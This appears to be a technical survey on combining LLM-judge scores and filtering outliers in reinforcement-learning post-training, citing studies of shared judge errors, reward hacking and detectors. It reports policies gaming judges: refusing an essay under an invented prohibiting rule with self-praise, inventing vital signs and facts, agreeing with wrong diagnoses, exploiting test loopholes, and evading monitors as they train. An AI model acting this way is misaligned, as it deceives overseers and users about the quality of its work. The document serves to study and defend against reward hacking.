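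Disagreement between judges doesn't show how large their shared error is. If N judges share an error b and each also has an independent error u of its own, the panel's average has an error variance of Var(b) + Var(u)/N. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected disagreement, meaning the variance of the scores around that average, is Var(u)(N − 1)/N, which does not contain b. Suppose two panels have five judges each, the first with Var(b) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25, and the second with Var(b) = 0 and Var(u) = 2. The first has an error variance of 1.05 and an expected disagreement of 0.2. The second has a lower error variance, 0.4, although its expected disagreement is eight times as large.

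### Three wrong judges out of five

Suppose five judges score four rollouts. Judges A, B and C add four points to any long response, while D and E score every response correctly. There is no random error.

| Rollout | Correct score | A, B and C | D and E | Mean | Median | Mean after the Hampel rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, short | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2, short | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
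| 3, long | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, long | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 8 | 8 |

The median keeps the whole error. Under GRPO, the correct scores would give the four responses, from best to worst, advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, but the medians give −0.45, −1.34, +1.34 and +0.45. Training then encourages both long responses and discourages both short ones. The plain mean does less damage. It gives advantages of +0.56, −1.30, +1.30 and −0.56, so training still encourages the best response and discourages the worst.

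For each long response, three of the five scores are equal, so the MAD is zero and the Hampel rule rejects the scores from D and E. The rule still rejects them if the scaled MAD has a minimum of one point, because they are four points from the median and the limit is then three. In total, the rule rejects four of the 20 scores. All four are correct, so the share of wrong scores rises from 30% to 37.5%.

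If D and E had instead underrated long responses by four points, the 20 scores would be the same, and the rule would correctly reject D and E.

Medians of real judges also preserve shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 84 confident errors, and the median of three other judges, all language models, gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

### How often models make the same mistakes

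In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the tempting options are also the ones that mislead a panel.

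Models also share errors in specialised fields. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but it was often outvoted.

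*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items that asked how one sentence relates to another. The majority of 100 human annotators set the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. People often disagree about these items, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion. Across four datasets, better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the weighting methods used the correct answers.

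The correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often all the judges fail together. Suppose there are two panels of three judges, each with four equally likely outcomes. In the first panel, either no judge is wrong or exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. In the second, either all three are wrong or exactly one is, which can also happen in three ways. In both panels, each judge is wrong half the time and the errors of any two judges are uncorrelated. But all three judges are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second panel and never in the first.

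*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures the effect for 67 language models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%.

### Whether stronger judges share more errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

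More recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

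A higher correlation does not mean more shared errors in total. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have the correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Putting in the average figures for each panel gives rough estimates for a typical pair of judges:

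| Judges | Error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | The same share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 25% | 21% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 0.8% |

Agreement between two strong judges is much more reliable than agreement between two weak ones. But when two strong judges agree, they are still wrong about seven times as often as a developer would expect from their individual accuracy.

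Wrong labels in the benchmark may again account for part of the correlation. If 3.5% of the labels were wrong, judges that erred independently 5% of the time would appear to have error rates of about 8% and an error correlation of about 0.37. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for a panel of open-weight judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. They do not identify the cause of the higher correlation.

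Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might hope. On RewardBench, the average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading and open-weight judges was only 0.07, but a panel of all 11 judges was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves.

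Gorbett and colleagues also compared pairs of models within and across families. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, this share was slightly higher across families than within them. Individual pairs differed far more than the two groups did, so the developer has to measure the errors of the particular judges on the panel.

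A judge can also share errors with the policy it scores. If it relies on its own knowledge, it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and underrated more accurate ones. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

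### Contradictions as evidence

Developers can detect some shared errors without human labels by adding a fact that the scores do not contain. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with their opposites, so that exactly one claim in each pair was true. If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they share an error, and a developer can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

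The check misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can measure how often this happens. On three of the four datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, while contradictions could show only 2% to 11% to be false.

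A developer could design a similar test for length. The judge would score a response, then the same response padded with repetition. If the padded version scores higher, the judge is rewarding length, however the other judges on the panel score it. Such a test only covers errors the developer has thought of.

### Training on a judge that shares the evaluator's errors

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) studies what happens when the judge used in training and the judge used for evaluation have the same weakness. It uses gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as its standard of quality.

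1. The standard scored responses to a wide range of prompts from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers used these to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Some learned to give only a score. Others first learned to imitate the standard's written reasoning, then practised predicting its scores through reinforcement learning.
3. Each judge supplied the rewards for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.
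4. The standard scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

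The judges' accuracy before policy training did not predict this. The table gives their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the standard | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitating the standard | 86.0 | Collapsed |
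| 4B, reasoning learned from the standard | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the standard | 89.3 | Rose |

The scores rose even though the responses were not good. When the researchers read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule prohibiting such essays. The judges already had instructions to give very low scores to responses crafted to win high ones. The researchers tried further changes to the prompt, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the trick.

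The high scores partly carried over to GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no role in training. It compared the responses with those of a baseline model on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The second policy in the table, which learned from a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar tricks.

| Test | Llama policy, 4B scoring judge | Llama policy, 8B comparison judge | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
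| Creative writing | 89.6% | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Hard prompts | 39.1% | 86.2% | 86.8% |

The scores therefore stayed high under an outside judge, at least for creative writing, but a person reading the responses could see that their quality had not improved. The Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark, so the weakness did not carry over equally in every case.

The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b, so it is unsurprising that they shared its blind spot. GPT-4.1 had no such connection, but a panel of all three would probably still have given many of these responses consistently high scores, so a robust filter would have had nothing to reject.

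### Rejections concentrated in one group

A filter can also remove the evidence of a problem. Suppose a training run produces 10,000 scores, and the judge's output often can't be parsed when the response is in Swahili.

| Language | Scores | Rejected | Rejection rate | Groups of eight that keep all their scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,500 | 95 | 1% | 92% |
| Swahili | 500 | 200 | 40% | 2% |
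| Both | 10,000 | 295 | 3% | – |

Someone reading a log that shows only the overall rate of 3% can't tell that the policy is losing much of its feedback in Swahili. The parsing failures that Acharya and colleagues counted on multilingual items were similarly uneven. Four of the 13 judges had none, while one produced more than a third.

The Hampel rule can remove nearly all of a task's training signal even when its overall rejection rate is low, because it deletes most rare successes when rewards are pass-or-fail. Suppose 5% of prompts belong to a hard task on which the policy succeeds in one attempt out of ten. If the rule rejects nothing elsewhere, the overall rejection rate is about 0.5%, yet the policy learns almost nothing about the task.

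A developer can catch both problems by counting, for each language and task, how many groups still contain different scores after filtering. This count is more informative than the rejection rate, but it covers only the categories the developer records.

### Smoother curves and a missing warning

Filtering also changes what the developer sees over time. In the earlier panel of five judges, three add four points to long responses. Suppose short responses deserve 6.5 on average and long ones 4.5, and the policy gradually learns to write more long ones.

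| Share of long responses | Correct average | Average of all scores | Average after filtering | Scores rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 8% |
| 80% | 4.9 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 32% |

The real quality falls by 1.2 points while the filtered average rises by the same amount. The average of all scores is also misleading, but it barely rises. The developer could have seen from the judges' growing disagreement that something had changed, but filtering hides this disagreement because the remaining judges agree perfectly on every response.

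The rejection rate has quadrupled, which is still a warning, so developers should save the unfiltered scores and plot the rejection rate and the disagreement between judges next to the filtered reward. A rising rejection rate does not show which judges are wrong, and if all five had overrated long responses, neither the rejection rate nor the disagreement would have changed.

### Random human audits

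Human reviewers can supply the evidence that the scores lack by auditing a random sample of responses. They rate each response without seeing the judges' scores, and the developer counts how many of the judges' scores were wrong by more than a set margin, such as two points.

The sample has to include both accepted and rejected scores. Wrong scores that were accepted reveal errors that most judges share, and correct scores that were rejected are false rejections. If the filter rejects 3% of scores, a random sample of 300 contains only about nine rejected scores, so drawing a separate sample from each group is better.

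Suppose the reviewers check 300 accepted scores and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An error rate above about 1% would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, which puts the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A handy approximation for clean samples is 3 divided by the sample size. The same method gives limits for other results:

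| Scores audited | Errors found | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies to the average over all the responses the sample was drawn from. If 5% of responses are in Swahili, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and 15 correct scores are compatible with an error rate of up to 18% in that language. A developer who needs the 1% limit for Swahili has to audit 300 Swahili scores.

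Reviewers could find more errors by concentrating on suspicious scores. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the highest-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. On new datasets the detector was much less reliable, and for some pairs of models it did worse than chance. Targeted checks help reviewers find examples to correct, but the limits in the table hold only for random samples.

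### When the reviewers are wrong too

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss half of them at random, a clean sample of 300 puts the error rate below 2% instead of 1%. If they never notice a certain kind of error, the audit puts no upper limit on how often it occurs.

People can have the same weaknesses as AI judges. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible or relevant. Reviewers like these might approve the long responses that judges A, B and C overrate. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set share the judges' biases, corrections based on it will be wrong without any sign of a problem. The paper proposes a way to estimate the overlap, but every real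 panel it tested failed the check that the estimate requires.

Errors by different people seem to be less alike than errors by different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting differs from judging responses, so this only indirectly supports using human reviewers. Their errors should be less like those of the AI judges if they are asked to open the references and check the facts instead of giving an overall impression.

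Afrin and Shihab show that when the developer compares several judges with one human score, random error in that score looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. The developer can solve this by having two reviewers score each response independently. The developer calculates each judge's gap from the first reviewer and from the second, then takes the covariance between the two sets of gaps. This cancels the reviewers' independent random errors but leaves the judges' shared error, along with any bias that both reviewers share.

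Audits also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on maths answers from weaker models, then tested them on answers from stronger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points for all nine combinations of judge and training method. A policy gets stronger as it trains, so each audit needs a fresh sample of its latest responses, whereas an anchor set keeps the same items throughout.

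## How a policy can come to exploit the filter

A policy trained on filtered scores becomes more likely to produce whatever scores high after filtering. The judge and the filter both determine the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit a weakness in either.

The code that combines scores can cause reward hacking even when every score is correct. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the sum of two rewards computed by programs, one for a correct answer to a maths problem and one for a response under 200 tokens. One problem asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A policy trained only on correctness reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while the policy trained on the sum answered 1 in eight tokens. The sum gives equal credit for a short answer and a correct one, and short answers are easier to produce. With Qwen3-4B, the probability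 of at least one correct answer in four attempts was 22.0% under the sum, but 58.1% when only correct answers could earn the brevity reward. Giving brevity a smaller weight delayed the collapse into short, wrong answers but didn't prevent it.

The contamination model behind most filters allows gross errors to take any value but treats their rate ε as a fixed property of the judge, and training changes that rate. If one kind of error raises the score and passes the filter, the rollouts that benefit get positive advantages, and later batches contain more of them. This can happen without the policy intending it or having any information about the filter. A filter that combines scores by taking their median can withstand errors of any size while they remain a minority, but nothing in the training ensures that they do.

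### When inflated scores become the majority

Suppose a judge gives a 10 to any response with a confident tone, although these responses deserve a 3. Other responses get the scores they deserve, usually 5 and occasionally 4 or 6. The filter applies the Hampel rule to each group of eight rollouts and raises the scaled MAD to one point if it is lower.

If three or fewer rollouts have the confident tone, the rule usually removes their scores of 10. If four do, the median lies between the two clusters and the rule removes nothing. If five or more do, the median is 10 and the rule removes the correct scores. If rollouts are independent, how often each case occurs depends on the share p of rollouts with the confident tone.

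| Share p | Three or fewer inflated scores | Exactly four | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| 60% | 17% | 23% | 59% |

The next table compares what the policy learns from two groups. The first has the scores 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 10 and 10, and the second has 4, 5, 6 and five 10s. Bounding moves distant scores to the edge of the range that the Hampel rule accepts, while the penalty replaces them with a 1. The last method subtracts the median instead of the mean but still divides by the ordinary standard deviation.

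| Method | First group: scores of 4, 5 and 6 | First group: inflated 10s | Second group: scores of 4, 5 and 6 | Second group: inflated 10s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a filter | −1.01, −0.56, −0.11 | +1.69 | −1.67, −1.26, −0.86 | +0.76 |
| Rejection | −1.73, 0, +1.73 | Removed | Removed | 0 |
| Bounding | −1.26, −0.54, +0.18 | +1.62 | −1.29 each | +0.77 |
| Penalty | 0, +0.55, +1.11 | −1.66 | −1.29 each | +0.77 |
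| Median baseline | −0.45, 0, +0.45 | +2.25 | −2.43, −2.02, −1.62 | 0 |

Rejection works well in the first group, where the policy learns to prefer the 6 to the 4. But it does not discourage the confident tone, because a removed rollout has no effect on the update. At a share of 20%, the groups that split four to four encourage the tone, and no group directly discourages it. Rejection therefore slows the spread of the error without reversing it. In the second group, the surviving scores are all 10, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, even though a chart of the filtered scores would show a perfect average of 10. If some of the inflated scores were 9s, the advantages would no longer all be zero, and the policy would learn to sound even more confident.

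Bounding barely helps under GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Lowering the 10s in the first group to 8 also reduces the standard deviation, so their advantage falls only from +1.69 to +1.62. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the same cap would lower their advantage from +3.75 to +2.25.

The penalty is the only method here that discourages the confident tone while it is rare. Once the tone is common, the same penalty falls on the correct scores. This change happens before the tone reaches a share of 50%, because at 50% groups with an inflated majority are as common as groups with an inflated minority, and four-to-four splits favour the inflated scores.

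The median baseline gives responses with inflated scores the largest advantage in the first group, because the median stays with the ordinary scores while the mean moves towards the 10s. In the second group, their advantage is zero, but the baseline strongly discourages all the other responses. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, those with inflated scores still become more likely.

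### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under certain conditions this does not limit the damage from errors that pass the filter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The penalty is based on the KL divergence

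D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

where Q(y) is the probability of response y under the starting model and P(y) is its probability under the trained policy. The argument has four premises:

1. A response's score is its true quality plus an error.
2. Among the starting model's responses, the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows.
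3. True quality is not heavy-tailed.
4. The average score under the starting model is finite, and each score depends only on the finished response.

A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though its true quality is no better than the starting model's.

The proof constructs such a policy. It takes all responses with scores above some large t and raises their total probability to c/t. Each of them adds more than t to the score with a probability of c/t, so the average rises by at least about c. If F(t) is the probability of a score above t under the starting model, the divergence is at most about

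(c/t) log(1/F(t))

For a heavy-tailed score, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, however large the constant c is.

For c = 1, the table shows that the average score rises by about 1.5 with the heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³, and by 1 with the exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
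|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 9.2 |

When the tail is heavy, the policy gets the same increase with less and less divergence by producing rarer but more extreme errors. This does not work when the tail is exponential.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together. They also prove that if errors are instead light-tailed, and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

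They then examined two open reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked light-tailed. A search for unusual text with high scores found nothing that a policy could use to raise its average score much at a small divergence. Producing the best example 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35.

### What bounding repairs

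A judge whose scores run from 1 to 10 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because no error exceeds nine points. A parser that rejects numbers outside the scale therefore rules out the catastrophic case. The bound has to apply to each score, because Kwa and colleagues show that if the code limits only the policy's average reward, nearly optimal policies may have almost no gain in quality.

Bounding can also distort a reward that should be large. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks. If its developer bounds the reward for each trade, the program is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

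More importantly, bounding the errors does not make them independent of quality. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example with a plausible judge. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its errors on responses between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to 0.

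In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b described earlier, most policies trained with non-reasoning judges collapsed although the scale had been bounded from the start.

### A penalty that resists heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, leave the scores alone and change the penalty. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence

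D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α)

with an order α above 1. This measure reacts strongly when the policy makes any response many times more likely than before, even if the response remains rare. In the last column of the table above, the cost therefore rises as the errors become more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average score when the probability of an error above t falls like e^(−t^θ), for any positive θ.

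They tested the penalty by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on the scores of a small reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. The score from a stronger, independent reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with a Rényi penalty.

Raising scores to a power does not change their order, so a method that replaced each score with its rank in the group would remove these artificial tails completely, without a new penalty. This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which the researchers trained a policy to attack a reward model directly and the rewards became heavy-tailed during training. Light tails like those Kwa and colleagues measured on ordinary responses may therefore not last through training. In this experiment too, the Rényi penalty kept the independent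 score from falling.

### Detectors with random and realistic errors

Some filters use a detector to flag suspicious responses, instead of measuring how far a score lies from the others. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what happens to a detector when a policy trains against it. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 400 steps on programming problems whose tests had a known loophole. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Without a detector, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

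The experiments tested two realistic detectors. One was an AI judge, Qwen3-235B, which rated how strongly a response showed signs of reward hacking. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Flagged responses lost 3 points, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

For comparison, the researchers built artificial detectors by randomly reversing true labels until each detector was right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% detectors matched or beat realistic detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at improving the policy's programming.

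Wong and colleagues explain the success of the 90% detector by comparing average rewards. A successful hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 in 90% of cases, so it averages 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and loses 3 points to false alarms in 10% of cases, so it averages about 1.25. The table extends this calculation to two other detectors. The figures for Qwen3-235B come from a test before training.

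| Detector | Hacks flagged | Other responses flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

If the detector's errors are random, it has to be right more than about 82% of the time before honest attempts earn more reward than hacking. With the 70% detector, hacking earns more than twice as much reward as an honest attempt, so a realistic detector that is no more accurate than this offers little protection.

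The calculation also separates two reasons for the realistic judge's failure. Even before training, the judge missed so many hacks that hacking earned as much reward as honest work. But on these figures it should still have outperformed the 70% detector, and it did not. The likely reason is that its errors, unlike random ones, follow patterns, and the policies adapted to them. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy on the policies' responses fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in that training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same responses, so the judges shared at least some weaknesses.

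A detector's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would hold up during training. Qwen3-235B was right on 85.7% of test responses and another judge, GLM 5.1, on 85.2%. Yet policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the detector solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Letting the judges reason before answering did not reliably help. By the end of training, it had made Qwen3-235B more accurate but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

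### Dropping flagged rollouts or penalising them

Wong and colleagues also compared the penalty with dropping rollouts. A dropped rollout does not count towards the group's mean or standard deviation and affects the update only through the KL penalty.

With the probe, dropping eliminated the adaptation measured under penalties. It did not eliminate hacking, because the policy could still learn the hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning. With the AI judge, dropping had no benefit.

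Even when a filter with perfect labels dropped every successful hack, reward hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The labels did not count attempts to use the loophole as hacks if they failed or came with a correct solution, so these attempts stayed in training and nothing discouraged them. As in the eight-rollout example, rejection keeps the policy from learning from an error but does not teach it to avoid that error.

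Dropping flagged rollouts also reduces the usable training data, because the few rollouts left in a group are more likely to have equal rewards, which provide no training signal. A filter that flags many rollouts therefore shrinks the effective batch.

A penalty does teach a policy to avoid hacking if it is large enough. If the 90% detector deducted 1.5 points instead of 3, a hack would still earn more on average than an honest attempt (2.15 points against 1.40). In the experiments, larger and more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, while small or rare ones had no effect. But the detector can also come to dominate the reward. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless responses that avoided the penalty. Across the whole study, such collapses occurred in only 12 of 670 runs.

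The best settings flagged responses more readily and used easier problems. They also used a stronger judge or, with probes, dropped flagged responses instead of penalizing them. Easier problems help because they raise the reward for honest attempts. Even without a detector, only 60% of runs on the easiest problems ended in hacking, and hacking began about 70 steps later.

Wong and colleagues then applied these settings to two tasks in which AI judges supplied much of the reward. The medical chat task had a loophole that rewarded agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Using a judge as the detector lowered the rate of hacking to that of policies trained without the loophole, without reducing accuracy. In a biography-writing task, the policies invented facts to make their texts more detailed. A stronger judge suppressed this, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points.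 The researchers conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and they recommend fixing the environment as well. They tested only one small model and loopholes they already knew about, so a developer facing unknown loopholes should expect worse results.

### Fixed thresholds

In the eight-rollout example, the filter fails because its limits change with the group's scores. A developer can instead set the limits once, using responses from the starting model. If those limits are 2 and 8, the filter removes scores of 10 whether two rollouts receive them or all eight do.

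When the policy improves, the filter also removes responses that deserve a 9, because they fall outside the limits. If the developer raises the limits as scores rise, the filter again depends on the policy it is supposed to check. Raising them safely requires separate evidence that the responses deserve the higher scores.

A fixed limit also leaves smaller errors in place. If a feature raises an ordinary response's score from 5 to 8, the score still passes, and training then favours that feature over honest responses that score 6. The limit restricts the size of the error but does not prevent the policy from learning to exploit it.

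### Outside reference data

A developer can use human labels to correct the judge before training, but how well this works depends on which responses people label. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that a judge may be accurate on the starting model's typical responses and still overrate a few rare ones. A random sample will probably miss these rare responses, even though training will lead the policy to them.

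Their method, envelope sampling, looks for such responses in advance:

1. Train a copy of the policy on the uncorrected judge, so that it finds the judge's errors.
2. Draw responses from this copy, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. In theory, the ideal weight for each response is the highest probability it could have after training on any reward close to the judge's.
3. Have experts label these responses, and use the labels to correct the judge.
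4. Train the original policy on the corrected judge.

The researchers tested this on notes that summarise conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revised the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

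| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling notes from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The sample size explains much of the difference. If 1.6% of ordinary notes contain this error, a sample of eight has only about a 12% chance of including at least one.

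A second test measured how many labels each approach needs. A model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge's scores would have raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% with envelope sampling. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it. The test allowed only two answers per question and used an exact calculation of the effect of training, so real training would be less tidy.

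Envelope sampling requires an additional training run as well as the expert labels. Its guarantee also assumes that the judge's scores are close to true quality, which Dandapanthula and colleagues admit is usually impossible to verify.

### Fresh audits

Labels collected before training go out of date as the policy changes, so a developer can also audit new rollouts during training and correct the judge or the filter between rounds. Auditing 300 rollouts every 50 steps of a 600-step run would take 3,600 human labels, and each correction may require retraining the judge.

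A good result on a fixed collection of examples is no substitute for this. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking on data from several public sources. The best model gave a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response 96.2% of the time. But the four strongest models that covered all the sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on transcripts in which a model used tools over several turns. None of the responses came from a policy that had trained against the detector, and such training would probably lower accuracy further.

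Audit results also affect training once the developer uses them to adjust the filter. The next audit then has to cover responses that pass the adjusted filter, because any errors the policy learns after the adjustment will appear in those responses.

### Early stopping

A developer can also stop training before hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues define onset as the point when at least half of all rollouts show hacking, which is too late for a filter that compares rollouts within a group. In the eight-rollout example, the filter stops removing inflated scores once a group contains four of them. This happens in 6% of groups when 20% of all scores are inflated, in 19% when 30% are, and in 41% when 40% are.

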